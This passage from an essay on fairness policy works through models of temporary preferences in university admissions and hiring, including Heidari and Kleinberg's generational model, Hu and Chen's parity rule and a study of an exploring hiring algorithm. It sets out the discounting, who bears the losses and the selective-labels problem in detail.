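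Assuming one child per person, the 7,920 successful members of D have children in A, which grows from 500,000 to 507,920 members. If the planner then returns to the predicted-best rule, all 100,000 places go to A again, but the larger pool raises the lowest ability admitted from 0.800 to 0.803. The university produces about 92,125 successes, a gain of 125 that recurs in every later generation because, in this model, a family that has reached A never leaves it.

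With discounting, the later gains are worth 125 × γ/(1 − γ) today, which exceeds the loss of 560 when γ is above about 0.82. Without discounting, a planner would recover the loss in the fifth generation, or after roughly 150 years if a generation lasts 30.

### What the net loss leaves out

The move displaces 10,000 people, 8,480 of whom would have succeeded. Of the people who take their places, 7,920 succeed and 2,080 fail. The net loss is therefore 560 successes, and the number of successes lost among the displaced is about fifteen times that.

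The later gain of 125 successes is also a net figure. In each later generation, the families that rose from D gain about 1,559 places and 1,437 successes, while the families that were in A all along lose the same number of places and about 1,312 successes. By the seventh generation, these later losers outnumber the 10,000 people the planner originally displaced. But their complaint is weaker, because they lost to better-qualified applicants under the predicted-best rule.

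As a group, the people alive at the time of the move lose by it, so all of the net gain goes to people not yet born. This weakens the ex ante defence of the displaced person's loss. Someone equally likely to be any of the million people alive has a 9.20 per cent chance of success under the predicted-best rule and a 9.14 per cent chance after the move. Such a person would favour the move only if they might also be someone born later. Rawls asks people to choose principles of justice without knowing which generation they belong to, but an actual applicant knows their own.

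Compensation is also harder to arrange than in the hiring example, where the people who gained could in theory have paid the displaced applicant. Unborn people cannot pay anyone, although a government could borrow money to compensate the 10,000 and leave later taxpayers to repay it. The policy also raises what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. Going to university affects whom people marry and when they have children, so many of the later beneficiaries would never have existed without the preference, and it is odd to say that the policy made them better off. This need not worry a utilitarian who simply adds up well-being, but it weakens the argument for anyone who thinks that only a benefit to a particular person can justify a loss to another.

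### Temporary and persistent preference

Heidari and Kleinberg prove that the planner should stop favouring D once group A exceeds a certain size. This follows from comparing the gain and loss from moving a single place.

Let *x* be the share of the population in A, and suppose all places currently go to A. The last person admitted has ability 1 − α/x. Giving that place to the ablest member of D costs

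τ − σα/x

successes now. The new student succeeds with probability σ and then adds one family to A. Each extra family in A adds σα²/(2x²) successes in every later generation, because the university has more people to choose from. The move is therefore worth making as long as

σ × σα²/(2x²) × γ/(1 − γ) > τ − σα/x.

As A grows, the left side shrinks, because a larger pool gains less from one more family. The right side grows, because the last person admitted from A is now abler. The two sides are equal when

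x* = (ασ/2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ))).

In the example, moving the first place from A to D loses 0.04 of a success and gains 0.0128 in each later generation, so it is worthwhile if γ is above 0.76. Moving 10,000 places at once requires a γ of 0.82, because each further place goes to a slightly less able member of D and displaces a slightly abler member of A.

This gives three kinds of policy in the example. If γ is below 0.76, the planner should follow the predicted-best rule from the start. If γ is between 0.76 and 0.97, the planner should favour the most able members of D only until enough families have moved into A. With γ at 0.9, for instance, the preference ends when A has grown from 50 to 63 per cent of the population. Above 0.97, x* is greater than 1, so the planner should keep favouring the most able members of D, however few remain.

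The other parameters shift these boundaries. A preference is more likely to be persistent when there are more places, when ability matters more, and when background matters less. If the example had 150,000 places, the predicted-best rule would already admit some members of D. Moving one more place would then cause almost no short-term loss, so any concern for later generations would justify some preference, and it would become persistent at a γ of about 0.92 instead of 0.97. Cutting τ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers that boundary to about 0.86. A large τ makes the society unfair, but it also increases the short-term loss from each departure from the ranking, so this planner does least for D where its members are furthest behind.

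The model speaks to Chief Justice Roberts's complaint that the Harvard and North Carolina programmes had no logical end point. A temporary preference does have one, and a statistician could check whether society had reached it. But a university would have to say how much it valued future generations before it could name the end point, and with a high enough value there would be none. (The model's groups are also defined by social position and not by race, so the Court's decision would not have forbidden the preference as such.)

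### How much should later generations count?

Governments have to choose annual discount rates for public projects. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the standard British rate at 3.5 per cent above inflation. *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* lists the components: 0.5 per cent for simply preferring benefits sooner, 1 per cent for the risk of a catastrophe, and 2 per cent because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. The rate for health benefits is 1.5 per cent, on the argument that the last component does not apply to them. The Treasury also uses lower rates for projects lasting more than thirty years.

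The table applies some constant yearly rates to the example, with thirty years to a generation.

| Yearly rate | γ per generation | Present value of later gains, against a loss of 560 | When the preference should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 0.36 | about 70 | It should never start |
| 1.5% | 0.64 | about 220 | It should never start |
| 1.0% | 0.74 | about 360 | It should never start |
| 0.5% | 0.86 | about 770 | When A reaches 57% |
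| 0.1% | 0.97 | about 4,100 | When A reaches 95% |
| 0% | 1 | unlimited | Never |

The row for 1 per cent is awkward for utilitarians. Someone who counts later people fully, and does not think a graduate's success matters less in a richer society, should drop the 0.5 and the 2 per cent. They should still keep the risk of catastrophe, because later people can benefit only if they exist. At the Treasury's figure of 1 per cent, that risk alone is enough to rule out the preference, even for the first place. In this example, the case for the preference therefore needs both impartiality between generations and a more optimistic view of the future than the Treasury's. With different values of α, σ and τ, it could need much less.

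### Utilitarian, prioritarian and desert-based views

Heidari and Kleinberg assume a narrowly utilitarian planner, who counts successes instead of well-being. They compare this view with prioritarian and desert-based views, which can support the same preference for different reasons.

Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In the example, if a success in D counts 8 per cent more than a success in A, the 7,920 successes gained already outweigh the 8,480 lost. The planner would then need neither a later gain nor a view about discounting. A utilitarian who counted well-being might say much the same, since a degree probably does more for someone who starts with less. Counting well-being would also include the value of growing up in A, which the model leaves out. Most of the children who move there never get a university place, but they presumably still benefit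 from the move.

On desert-based views, places should go to the people who have earned them. If ability earns a place, the displaced applicants have little to complain about, since their abilities were at most 0.82 and their replacements' were at least 0.98. They ranked higher only because background added 0.2 to their chances. This is close to Nagel's point that displaced candidates may lose an advantage they were not strictly owed. But a planner who followed this principle consistently would admit the ablest tenth of each group, which would produce 86,000 successes, an immediate loss of 6,000. If people instead deserve places according to what they are likely to achieve with them, the predicted-best rule is just, and the 10,000 displaced applicants have a real grievance.

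Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, compare helping the neediest first with helping whoever will gain most at once. In their model, people's welfare rises when they get help and falls when they do not. Better-off people gain at least as much from help as worse-off people, and lose no more without it. A planner who always picks the largest immediate gain tends to keep helping the same few people while everyone else's welfare falls. Always helping the worst off does less well at first, but eventually lifts everyone to a level where going without help does less harm. In simulations that started from US household survey data, helping the worst off also did less well at first and better later.

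The result holds only if the budget is large enough to keep everyone's welfare from falling over the long run. If help always raises a person's welfare by 3 units and neglect always lowers it by 1, the planner must be able to help more than a quarter of the population in each period. If resources are too scarce for any policy to do this, the utilitarian policy does better instead. Wu and colleagues also measure success by the average growth of welfare in the limit of infinite time. This measure gives no weight to temporary losses, however long they last, so their theorem does not show whether the wait is worthwhile for a planner whose γ is 0.8 or 0.9.

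### Does the advantage pass to the next generation?

The argument depends on a parent's success improving the children's chances, and an unplanned change to French exams in 1968 provides some evidence that it does. After the student protests and strikes that May, the authorities replaced the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam that gives access to university, with oral tests held on a single day. About 30 per cent more people passed than in neighbouring years. University exams were easier too. Maurin and McNally (2008), in *Vive la Révolution! Long-Term Educational Returns of 1968 to the Angry Students*, compared men born in 1948 and 1949, who were at the right stage to benefit, with men born in 1946 and 1952.

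Men born in the years that benefited from the easier exams earned 2 to 3 per cent more. Only a minority of them had stayed in education because of those exams, and that minority earned about 14 per cent more for each extra year of higher education. The children of men born in these years also did better. About 11 per cent of children were usually two years behind at school at fifteen, but the rate was 4.3 percentage points lower for those whose fathers were born in 1948 and 3.1 points lower for those whose fathers were born in 1949. Some of the benefit may have come through the mothers, because the affected men were more likely to have children with highly educated women.

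This supports the direction of the model's main mechanism, but France let more people through without displacing anybody, and middle-class families gained most. The study also measures the children's progress at school, not their adult careers. Heidari and Kleinberg's basic model makes the stronger assumption that one success gives a family the full advantages of A forever.

### Families that fall back

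The result depends heavily on the gains lasting for ever. Suppose that, after the first generation of children, one in ten A families fell to D and one in ten D families rose to A in every generation, for reasons unrelated to university. The extra membership of A would shrink by a fifth each generation, since a tenth of the families that had risen would fall back and another tenth would have risen anyway. The gains would be 125, 100, 80 and so on, adding up to about 625 with no discounting, and γ would have to be at least 0.98 for them to outweigh the short-term loss. If more than about 11 per cent of families moved each way, the gains would never outweigh the loss. So the argument is strongest in a rigid society, where hardly anybody from D can rise without a university place.

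The example also assumes that displaced members of A lose their own success but still pass every advantage on to their children. If half of the 8,480 who would have succeeded had children in D because of the displacement, A would grow by only 3,680, and the break-even γ would rise from 0.82 to 0.91. If more than 93 per cent did, A would not grow. Bleemer's finding that applicants who just missed Berkeley did about as well elsewhere suggests that this share may be small where good alternatives exist. It could be much larger in a country with one good university and few other routes to a professional job.

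Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, drop the assumption that status is permanent. They model two groups with identical prospects, such as two ethnic groups, each containing people of high and low status. A college gives priority to people of high status. Those it admits have a high chance of gaining or keeping high status in the next generation, while those it rejects can lose it. If one group begins ahead, the gap closes on average even if the college gives the other group no preference. But the more college affects status, the more slowly the gap closes. With places for 30 per cent of people and a 90 per cent chance that college confers high status, a gap that is already small shrinks by about 14 per cent a generation, so it would take almost five generations to halve.

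The gap becomes permanent once the model includes a small network effect. People whom the college rejects get a slightly better chance of high status if their group is ahead, perhaps because its members help one another find jobs. With the same figures, a network advantage of 3 percentage points is enough to sustain the gap, and at 15 points the trailing group disappears from the college.

In Heidari and Kleinberg's basic model, the planner can end a temporary preference because families that have risen stay where they are. If Pokharel and colleagues are right about networks, a planner who ended the preference once two groups were level could see the gap reopen as soon as one group edged ahead by chance. They acknowledge that chance matters little in populations as large as a national university system, and much more where a handful of people compete for a fellowship or a promotion. But a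 large group needs only a slight lead for the network effect to begin.

### What the planner has to know and control

The planner in the model also knows everyone's ability exactly. If the planner could identify able members of D only roughly, so that the 10,000 chosen had an average ability of 0.90 instead of 0.99, the short-term loss would be 1,280 instead of 560, and the move would be worthwhile only if γ were above 0.92. If the planner chose them at random, γ would have to be above 0.99. The predicted-best rule in the example never admits anybody from D, so a university that had always followed it would have no record of how such students perform, and its estimates of σ and τ for them would be guesses. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are missing for rejected applicants.

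The parameters must also stay the same for a very long time. An extra family in A adds to later successes only because background matters. If better schools removed the advantage τ after four generations, the gains would stop at about 500, which is less than the loss of 560 even without discounting. A society that expects to become fairer by other means therefore has less reason to make this sacrifice.

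After a single round of preference, later planners only have to follow the predicted-best rule, which a planner with no interest in the future would do anyway, so no commitment is needed. A preference lasting several generations requires each planner to accept a new loss, but planners who share the same constant γ will agree about when to stop. Commitment becomes a problem if the discount rate is lower for the distant future, as the Treasury's is. A government could then approve a sacrifice for the next generation to make and, when the time came, prefer to postpone it again.

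Planners must also decide whether to act all at once or gradually. In Heidari and Kleinberg's model, reassigning many places in one generation increases the loss from each, which favors spreading the preference out. *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (2022) describes a group whose average wealth must reach a certain level before it keeps rising on its own. Part of any smaller subsidy is lost before the group reaches that level, so a planner who cares enough about the future does best with one large payment. If disadvantage works the same way, a small preference spread over many years could displace people in every generation and still leave the group where it began.

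The model assumes that families do not change their behaviour, although real ones might work harder or less hard at school if they expected a preference. It also assumes a fixed number of university places, which matters most to the 10,000 displaced applicants. Extra teaching that raised the new students' chances by 5.6 percentage points would remove the net loss of 560, but it would still displace the same 10,000 people. Adding 10,000 places for the most able members of D would produce the same 7,920 successes, move the same number of families into A and displace nobody in that generation, but taxpayers would have to pay for the places. Under Dworkin's second condition, a university that could expand by a tenth at a reasonable cost could not justify imposing the loss on those applicants instead.

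## A temporary parity rule in entry-level hiring

In Heidari and Kleinberg's model of university places, the admission rule does not affect how hard people prepare. In Hu and Chen's *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018), hiring rules do affect whether people train. People compare the cost of training with the wage they expect, and training costs more in a group whose members have rarely done well in skilled jobs. Two equally able groups can therefore stay unequal even if every employer treats applicants alike. Hu and Chen propose a parity rule for entry-level jobs, which should become unnecessary once the groups are equal.

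### How a group's reputation feeds on itself

Workers in the model start in a temporary labour market, where firms must hire from each group in proportion to its share of the population. They later move to a permanent market, where firms hire as they please. Anyone who does not get a skilled job in the first market cannot compete for one in the second. Outcomes in each market affect the other.

1. Each group has a reputation, which is the share of its members who have recently done well in skilled jobs.
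2. A better reputation makes training cheaper for the group's young people, for instance because they grow up with more resources and contacts. Abler people also find training cheaper, but ability has the same distribution in both groups.
3. Young people see how much training firms require. They train to exactly that level if the cost is no more than the extra wage, and otherwise do not train.
4. Training makes a worker more likely to be qualified. Qualified workers find it easier to work hard, and those who work hard more often get good results.
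5. Permanent employers judge each worker by these results. The results also update the group's reputation, which sets the cost of training for the next generation.

Economists had described a simpler version of this trap in the early 1970s, when Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory of statistical discrimination. If employers believe that one group is less skilled, they hold its members to a higher standard. Fewer people in that group then think training is worthwhile, and the employers' belief comes true.

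### Why a group-blind rule can keep the gap

Suppose 1,000 young people from each of two groups, W and B, enter a market with 600 skilled entry-level jobs. Ability runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A skilled job pays an extra wage of 1. Training to level *t* costs a member of W *t* × (1 − ability), and costs a member of B with the same ability 1.5 times as much. A recruit trained to level *t* does well with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/2).

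Group-blind firms set one training requirement for everybody, which has to be 2.78 to fill 600 jobs. Meeting it is worthwhile for members of W with ability above 0.64, but only for members of B with ability above 0.76, so firms hire 360 people from W and 240 from B. All the recruits have the same training, and 75 per cent of them do well in each group. An auditor who checked whether firms treated equally trained applicants equally would find that they did.

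But 27 per cent of W's young people have now done well in a skilled job, against 18 per cent of B's. If the cost of training is inversely proportional to a group's reputation, the next generation of B again pays 50 per cent more than W, and firms again hire 360 people from W and 240 from B. The gap therefore never closes, although the groups are equally able.

### What the parity rule changes

Under the parity rule, firms hire the 300 people in each group with ability above 0.70. They have to accept a training level of 2.22 from B, where training is expensive, but can require 3.33 from W. In the first generation, 81 per cent of W's recruits and 67 per cent of B's do well, so the gap in reputation falls from 9 points to about 4. It then roughly halves in each generation, because training gets cheaper for B and firms can require more of it from B. Eventually both reputations settle at about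 22.5 per cent and firms require 2.78 from everyone, which they would then do even without the rule.

Hu and Chen prove that under parity their model always reaches a single stable state with equal reputations, however unequal the groups were at first. Parity gives both groups the same share of jobs and recruits of the same ability, so their results can differ only because one group has more qualified recruits. Some unqualified workers do well and some qualified ones do badly, which makes the gap in results smaller than the gap in qualifications. The proof also assumes that a gap in results never produces a larger gap in qualifications in the next generation, and it would not hold if training responded more sharply to reputation than this.

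In the example, the rule also reduces training among the 240 members of B who would have got jobs anyway, from 2.78 to 2.22, because firms ask less of them. Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury warned in 1993 that preferences can backfire in this way, by weakening the incentive to train. Hu and Chen avoid this outcome in the long run only because a better reputation makes training easier.

### Who loses during the transition

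In each generation, the rule displaces 60 members of W, those with abilities between 0.64 and 0.70, and gives their jobs to 60 more able members of B. The 300 members of W who still get jobs also lose, because they pay a fifth more for training. Hu and Chen acknowledge that outcomes on the way to equality may not be fair to individuals or to groups.

Firms lose about 6 good recruits out of 450 in the first generation. If the rule took effect after people had trained, firms would have to hire 60 untrained members of B and would lose 45 good recruits, while 60 members of W would have paid for training they could not use. Announcing the rule a generation of recruits in advance avoids most of these losses.

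So far the example includes no later gain to offset these losses. It ends with the same 450 good recruits, divided equally, so a utilitarian who counted only successes would have no reason to adopt the rule. Hu and Chen find a gain in the permanent market, where only people above a certain ability think it worthwhile to keep working hard. Suppose the threshold is 0.73. The 60 displaced members of W would have lost their skilled jobs at that stage anyway. But group-blind firms also shut out members of B with abilities between 0.73 and 0.76, who would have kept skilled jobs if hired. Under parity these people get permanent jobs, and Hu and Chen conclude that the result is a Pareto improvement on group-blind hiring.

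The conclusion holds only if firms want more skilled workers than they can find and the wage is already at its maximum, since otherwise the additional workers would push wages down for everyone. In the example, the ability needed for a permanent job must also be below 0.76. If it were 0.80, group-blind firms would have shut out nobody who could have kept a permanent job. Hu and Chen also compare only permanent jobs. The displaced members of W still lose a temporary job and its wage, which after training costs was worth up to a sixth of the extra pay. This loss is modest but enough to fail a strict Pareto test.

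Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, used simulations to estimate the employer's short-term loss. The simulated firm fills up to 20 places from 60 candidates, half from each group, and pays for each interview. The two groups are equally good on average, but one group's scores are too low. With a bias factor of 0.7, a candidate who deserves 50 scores 35. Requiring equal numbers of recruits from each group, on average over many searches, then reduces the firm's utility (the total score of its recruits minus the cost of interviews) by less than 6 per cent. Without the requirement, the firm would hire roughly 15 people from the favoured group and 5 from the other, so the rule moves about five places. The loss is not always so small, as Jabbari and Wang's single-round result showed.

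When Aminian and colleagues measured utility by the candidates' true quality, the parity rule made the firm better off at every level of bias. This follows largely from their assumption that the groups are equally good. If the scores are wrong, the predicted-best rule makes mistakes, and parity corrects some of them. But in Hu and Chen's first generation, B's recruits are less well trained, so the loss is real. Because of the selective labels problem, an employer looking at low scores cannot easily tell which situation it is in.

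Parity can also be too strict. When bias was very heavy, the simulated firm left some places empty to keep the numbers equal, and a lower quota for the disadvantaged group worked better.

### Who should pay

An individual firm has little reason to adopt the rule on its own. If there are fifty firms of equal size, one that accepts less-trained recruits bears the whole cost and gets about a fiftieth of the benefit of B's better reputation. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that an employer who hires people for their potential and supports them may also lose them to another employer before recovering the cost. This is what normally happens in Hu and Chen's model, because every worker eventually leaves the temporary market. Hu and Chen assume that all firms obey the rule, which spreads the cost but requires enforcement.

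The same chapter, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes three views of equal opportunity, which divide the costs differently.

| View | What it requires | Who pays for helping the disadvantaged group | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Similar treatment for people who are similarly qualified now | No one | One training requirement for everybody |
| Middle | Discounting differences in qualifications that come from past injustice | The decision-maker, who may pass the cost on to applicants | Equal hiring rates, with a lower requirement for B |
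| Broad | A society in which people of equal ability and ambition can develop equally | Taxpayers | Public money for B's extra training costs |

The narrow view requires only changes that also help the employer, such as more relevant criteria or better data, so nobody loses by it. In the example, the gap would remain, and able members of B would keep missing out on skilled jobs. The narrow view would, however, support correcting the biased scores in Aminian and colleagues' simulations.

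The parity rule belongs to the middle view, which holds that some institutions should accept a loss to remedy injustice even if they may never get an equal return. Barocas and co-authors stress that this view does not depend on the decision-maker's long-term self-interest. In the hiring example, though, most of the loss falls on applicants from W, who lose jobs or pay more for training. The employer's loss of 6 good recruits out of 450 is small by comparison.

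Under the broad view, the government would pay a third of B's training costs, so that training cost both groups the same. Group-blind firms would then hire 300 people from each group without a parity rule. If they required a training level of 3.33 from everybody, 81 per cent of recruits would do well, a higher share than either hiring rule achieves in the first generation. For each recruit from B, the subsidy would be about a quarter of the extra wage. The same 60 members of W would still miss out, because there are only 600 jobs, but they would lose to more able people with the same training.

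The chapter's argument for the middle view is also stronger for first jobs than for later ones. It cites the economist John Roemer, who describes disagreements about equal opportunity as disagreements about "when the competition starts." People well into their careers have had some chance to show their ability, so an employer has better grounds for taking their records at face value. Young applicants' records largely reflect their families and schools. Hu and Chen make the same distinction, with parity in the temporary market and free choice in the permanent one.

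### Whether the gains last

Hu and Chen expect the rule to fall into disuse once the groups are level. But suppose that in the example, chance leaves W with a reputation of 23 per cent and B with 22 after the rule has ended. If training costs are inversely proportional to reputation, this gap will last, as the original one did. If they are inversely proportional to its square, the gap will grow, and W will be getting twice as many skilled jobs as B within four generations. If they are inversely proportional to its square root, the gap will close by itself, but the original gap would have too. A temporary rule is therefore both necessary and sufficient only if large gaps persist and small ones close without help.

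In their basic model in *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi describe a labour market in which a firm judges applicants from a group more accurately if it has recently hired many people from that group, since it has seen how they performed. When its information is poor, the firm assumes that most applicants are close to average, so few seem good enough to hire. It then learns even less about the group. The basic model does not include training.

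In one case that Baek and Makhdoumi plot, a firm with perfect information would hire 16 per cent of a group's applicants. With the imperfect information the model allows, the hiring rate settles at about 6.7 per cent if it starts above roughly 4.2 per cent, and otherwise falls to zero. If a rule held the rate at 4 per cent for twenty rounds, the firm would be hiring almost nobody from the group within about twelve rounds of the rule ending. A single round at 6.7 per cent would keep the rate there permanently. They conclude that a short, drastic intervention works better than a long, mild one. They also prove that matching the hiring rate of an established group is always drastic enough, provided the group has a hiring rate above zero that can sustain itself.

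A small group may have no level of hiring above zero that can last without the rule. If the group in this example had half as many applicants, its hiring would fall to zero whenever the rule ended, however strict the rule had been. Competition for a fixed number of jobs makes this worse. When jobs are scarce enough, the smaller of two groups eventually gets none, even if both start with the same hiring rate.

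These results depend on information going out of date. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), by Junpei Komiyama and Shunya Noda, models firms that also lack data on minority applicants but can use old data indefinitely. There, a temporary preference is the best policy, and firms can drop it once they have learned enough. Hiring one person in each of a hundred rounds then teaches a firm as much as hiring a hundred people at once. Baek and Makhdoumi's assumption seems closer to most workplaces, where jobs change and the staff who knew earlier recruits leave, though information about a stable job may remain useful for a long time. (Screening algorithms that keep learning can also explore deliberately instead of following a quota.)

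Evidence from real policies is thin, and it mostly shows gains fading. Baek and Makhdoumi cite early figures showing that Black enrolment fell at three-quarters of colleges after the 2023 ruling against racial preferences. They suggest that decades of preferences may not have produced a self-sustaining improvement, though they admit that this simplifies a complicated history. *The temporary impact of permanent employment incentives* (2025) studied an Italian incentive for employers to make fixed-term jobs permanent, which was temporarily extended to workers under 35 in 2018. Employers responded quickly, but the difference between eligible and ineligible workers disappeared within a year. According to *Screening Workers with Affirmative Action* (2026), a 2022 experiment by Dianat and colleagues found that subsidising firms tended to reduce statistical discrimination only briefly. Neither the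 Italian scheme nor the experiment closely tests Hu and Chen's proposal, because both paid employers instead of requiring parity. The Italian scheme was also not meant to change employers' beliefs about a disadvantaged group.

Even a successful rule might have to be reinstated, because chance alone can open a gap between identical groups. Pokharel and colleagues measured how large that gap can get in their model of college places. With only ten people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, nearly all the high-status people belonged to one group at some point in a typical run of a hundred generations. With about a hundred people in each group, the largest gap was about half the maximum possible. One firm's annual intake or a specialised trade may be no larger than that.

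Such gaps become permanent only with a network effect, but a small one can be enough. In a more detailed simulation with 500 people in each group, Pokharel and colleagues gave people in the leading group who missed college a boost in ability, averaging 6 per cent of what college provided. The leading group then took about 60 per cent of the places in the long run, and with a boost of 24 per cent it often took more than 70 per cent. They conclude that reaching parity once is not enough. A permanent parity rule would deal with this better than a temporary one, and firms would lose little by following it while the groups were level, because they would be hiring in nearly equal proportions anyway.

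## Choosing whom to interview at a large firm

A parity rule fixes the mix of recruits in advance, regardless of what firms have learned about the groups they hire from. An employer can instead build exploration into the software that ranks its applicants. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) tested this idea in *Hiring as Exploration*, using records from a large American company. They compared its recruiters with two algorithms, one that follows the predicted-best rule and one that adds a bonus for applicants whose prospects are uncertain.

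### The firm and the prediction

Li and colleagues do not name the company, which is in the Fortune 500. Its records cover 88,666 applications for permanent jobs in data science, finance and business analysis between January 2016 and April 2019. An opening attracts about 200 applicants. Recruiters reject 95 per cent of them from their applications alone, and the firm hires about one in ten of the people it interviews. Black and Hispanic applicants sent in 13 per cent of the applications but got fewer than 5 per cent of the jobs.

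Interviews take skilled staff away from other work, so Li and colleagues counted an interview as a success if the firm made an offer and the applicant accepted. They trained both algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017, then had them choose among the 39,947 that arrived in 2018 and early 2019. Each algorithm had to pick as many people every month as the recruiters had, 2,275 in all. Li and colleagues retrained both after every 100 applications.

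Both algorithms start from the same rough prediction, which uses 106 facts about each applicant, including degrees, previous employers, race and gender. Given one interviewee whom the firm hired and one whom it did not, the model scores the hired one higher 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

### How the bonus changes the ranking

The predicted-best algorithm ranks people by their predicted chance of a hire. The exploring algorithm ranks them by

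score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × B

where B is larger the more an applicant differs from the people whose outcomes the firm has already seen. Statisticians call this score an upper confidence bound, because it estimates how good the applicant could plausibly turn out to be. (The multiplier 1.96 is the usual one for a 95 per cent margin of error.) The full formula for B combines all the facts about an applicant. With a single yes-or-no fact, it reduces to

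B = |x − p| / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of past interviewees, p is the share of them with the characteristic, and x is 1 for an applicant who has it and 0 for one who does not.

Suppose the firm has interviewed 2,000 people, of whom 100 had attended a community college, which offers two-year degrees. The model's predicted chance of being hired is 0.30 for Ana, who did not attend one, and 0.20 for Ben, who did.

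- Ana's bonus is 1.96 × 0.05/√95 = 0.01, so her score is 0.31.
- Ben's bonus is 1.96 × 0.95/√95 = 0.19, so his score is 0.39.

With one interview left, the predicted-best algorithm picks Ana and the exploring algorithm picks Ben. Choosing Ben means a short-term loss of 0.10 of a hire, and Ana loses the interview.

If the firm interviews 300 more people from community colleges and still predicts 0.20 for Ben, his bonus falls to 0.09 and Ana is ahead again, by 0.32 to 0.29. If those 300 people do better than expected, the prediction for people like Ben rises and they keep getting interviews without the bonus. The exploring algorithm's preference shrinks by itself as evidence accumulates, unlike the admissions preferences that Chief Justice Roberts criticised, and nobody has to set an end date or a target share.

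### Whom each method would have interviewed

Li and colleagues could compare the make-up of the three groups of interviewees directly, since the firm knew the race and gender of nearly all its applicants. But they had to estimate how many of the algorithms' choices the firm would have hired.

| | Recruiters | Predicted-best algorithm | Exploring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic interviewees | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
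| Asian interviewees | 56.8% | 55.5% | 42.6% |
| White interviewees | 33.8% | 40.2% | 33.0% |
| Women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Interviewees hired | about 10% | about 32% | about 27% |
| Interviews per hire | 10 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Given these shares, a Black or Hispanic applicant had roughly a 4 per cent chance of an interview when recruiters chose, and would have had a 2 per cent chance under the predicted-best algorithm and a 10 per cent chance under the exploring one. An Asian applicant would have had about a 4 per cent chance under the exploring algorithm, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent under either of the other methods.

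The exploring algorithm is not told to favour any group, but race affects the bonus it gives unusual applicants. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian made an applicant look less unusual. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Asian share of interviewees rose to 63 per cent and the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' figure. The share of interviewees hired fell only slightly. An employer worried about the legality of scoring people by race could therefore leave out these data and still keep some of the gain in representation.

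They also tried a quota, which made the predicted-best algorithm match the racial mix of the applicants within every batch of 100. The estimated share of interviewees hired fell from 32 to about 10 per cent. They attribute this to the quota's rigid timing, because the firm has to interview minority applicants in batches where few are strong and turn them away in batches where many are. Under the quota, fewer than one interviewee in five was Black or Hispanic. Even if the firm had hired none of them, the rate would have fallen only to about 26 per cent, provided the other interviewees were as good as before. Most of the drop must have another cause, perhaps the quota's effect on which White and Asian applicants got interviews, or noise in the estimate. The result is therefore weak evidence against a parity rule like the one Hu and Chen propose.

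### Estimating outcomes for people the firm never interviewed

The selective labels problem affects both the training of a hiring algorithm and any later attempt to judge it.

A firm doesn't learn whether the applicants it doesn't interview would have been hired. Some companies that sell screening software avoid this problem by training on recruiters' decisions instead of on hires, or by counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Both approaches treat a recruiter's rejection as proof that the applicant was unsuitable. Li and colleagues trained their algorithms only on people the firm had interviewed, and used three methods to judge the results.

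Li and colleagues looked only at the 2,275 people the firm interviewed in the test period, whose outcomes are known. Those with higher scores from either algorithm were more likely to be hired. The researchers also built a model of the recruiters' preferences, and the applicants it ranked highest were, if anything, slightly less likely to be hired. This method needs no guesses about missing outcomes, but it can mislead if recruiters are good at spotting hopeless applicants. Those applicants never reach an interview, so the data would leave out the recruiters' main contribution.

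The second method, reweighting, uses people who were interviewed to stand in for similar people who were not. Suppose an algorithm picks 100 computer scientists and 100 theatre graduates. The recruiters interviewed 50 of the computer scientists, and the firm hired 20. They interviewed five of the theatre graduates, and the firm hired one. Each interviewed computer scientist then counts for two people and each interviewed theatre graduate for twenty, which gives an estimate of 20 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 60 hires out of 200, or 30 per cent. The figures of 32 and 27 per cent come from this method.

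The analysis assumes that the recruiters interviewed at least some applicants of every type the algorithm would choose, and Li and colleagues found no evidence against this. It also assumes that the recruiters did not pick their five theatre graduates for some strength missing from the data. Li and colleagues think this second assumption is plausible because the recruiters saw little beyond the recorded facts, though they could see, for example, exactly which university an applicant had attended.

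They could test this further because the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. The strict recruiters did not end up with better interviewees, as they should have if recruiters were good at judging applicants. This is reassuring about applicants near the borderline, but weaker evidence about people whom almost any recruiter would reject.

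Even if both assumptions hold, a few hires can change the estimates substantially. In the theatre example, one more hire among the five graduates would raise the estimate from 30 to 40 per cent. The exploring algorithm is designed to select unusual applicants, so its estimate of 27 per cent probably depends more on such small groups than the predicted-best algorithm's estimate of 32 per cent does.

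**Comparing lenient and strict recruiters.** The third method looks at borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned a lenient recruiter. It assumes that applicants were assigned to recruiters at random, that a recruiter's leniency affected hiring only through the interview, and that a lenient recruiter would interview anyone a strict one would. To check the last assumption, Li and colleagues modelled the preferences of strict and lenient recruiters separately and found that the two groups ranked applicants fairly similarly.

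The firm hired 8.5 per cent of the borderline applicants to whom the exploring algorithm gave an above-average score, and 6.3 per cent of the rest. For the predicted-best algorithm, the figures were 8.5 and 5.6 per cent. Both gaps are in the same direction as the other methods' results, but are small enough to be due to chance. The algorithms differ more clearly in whom they would benefit. Among borderline applicants, 4.5 per cent of those the predicted-best algorithm scored highly were Black or Hispanic, against 13.9 per cent of those it scored poorly. For the exploring algorithm, the shares were 9.8 and 6.9 per cent.

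### Which baseline to measure the loss from

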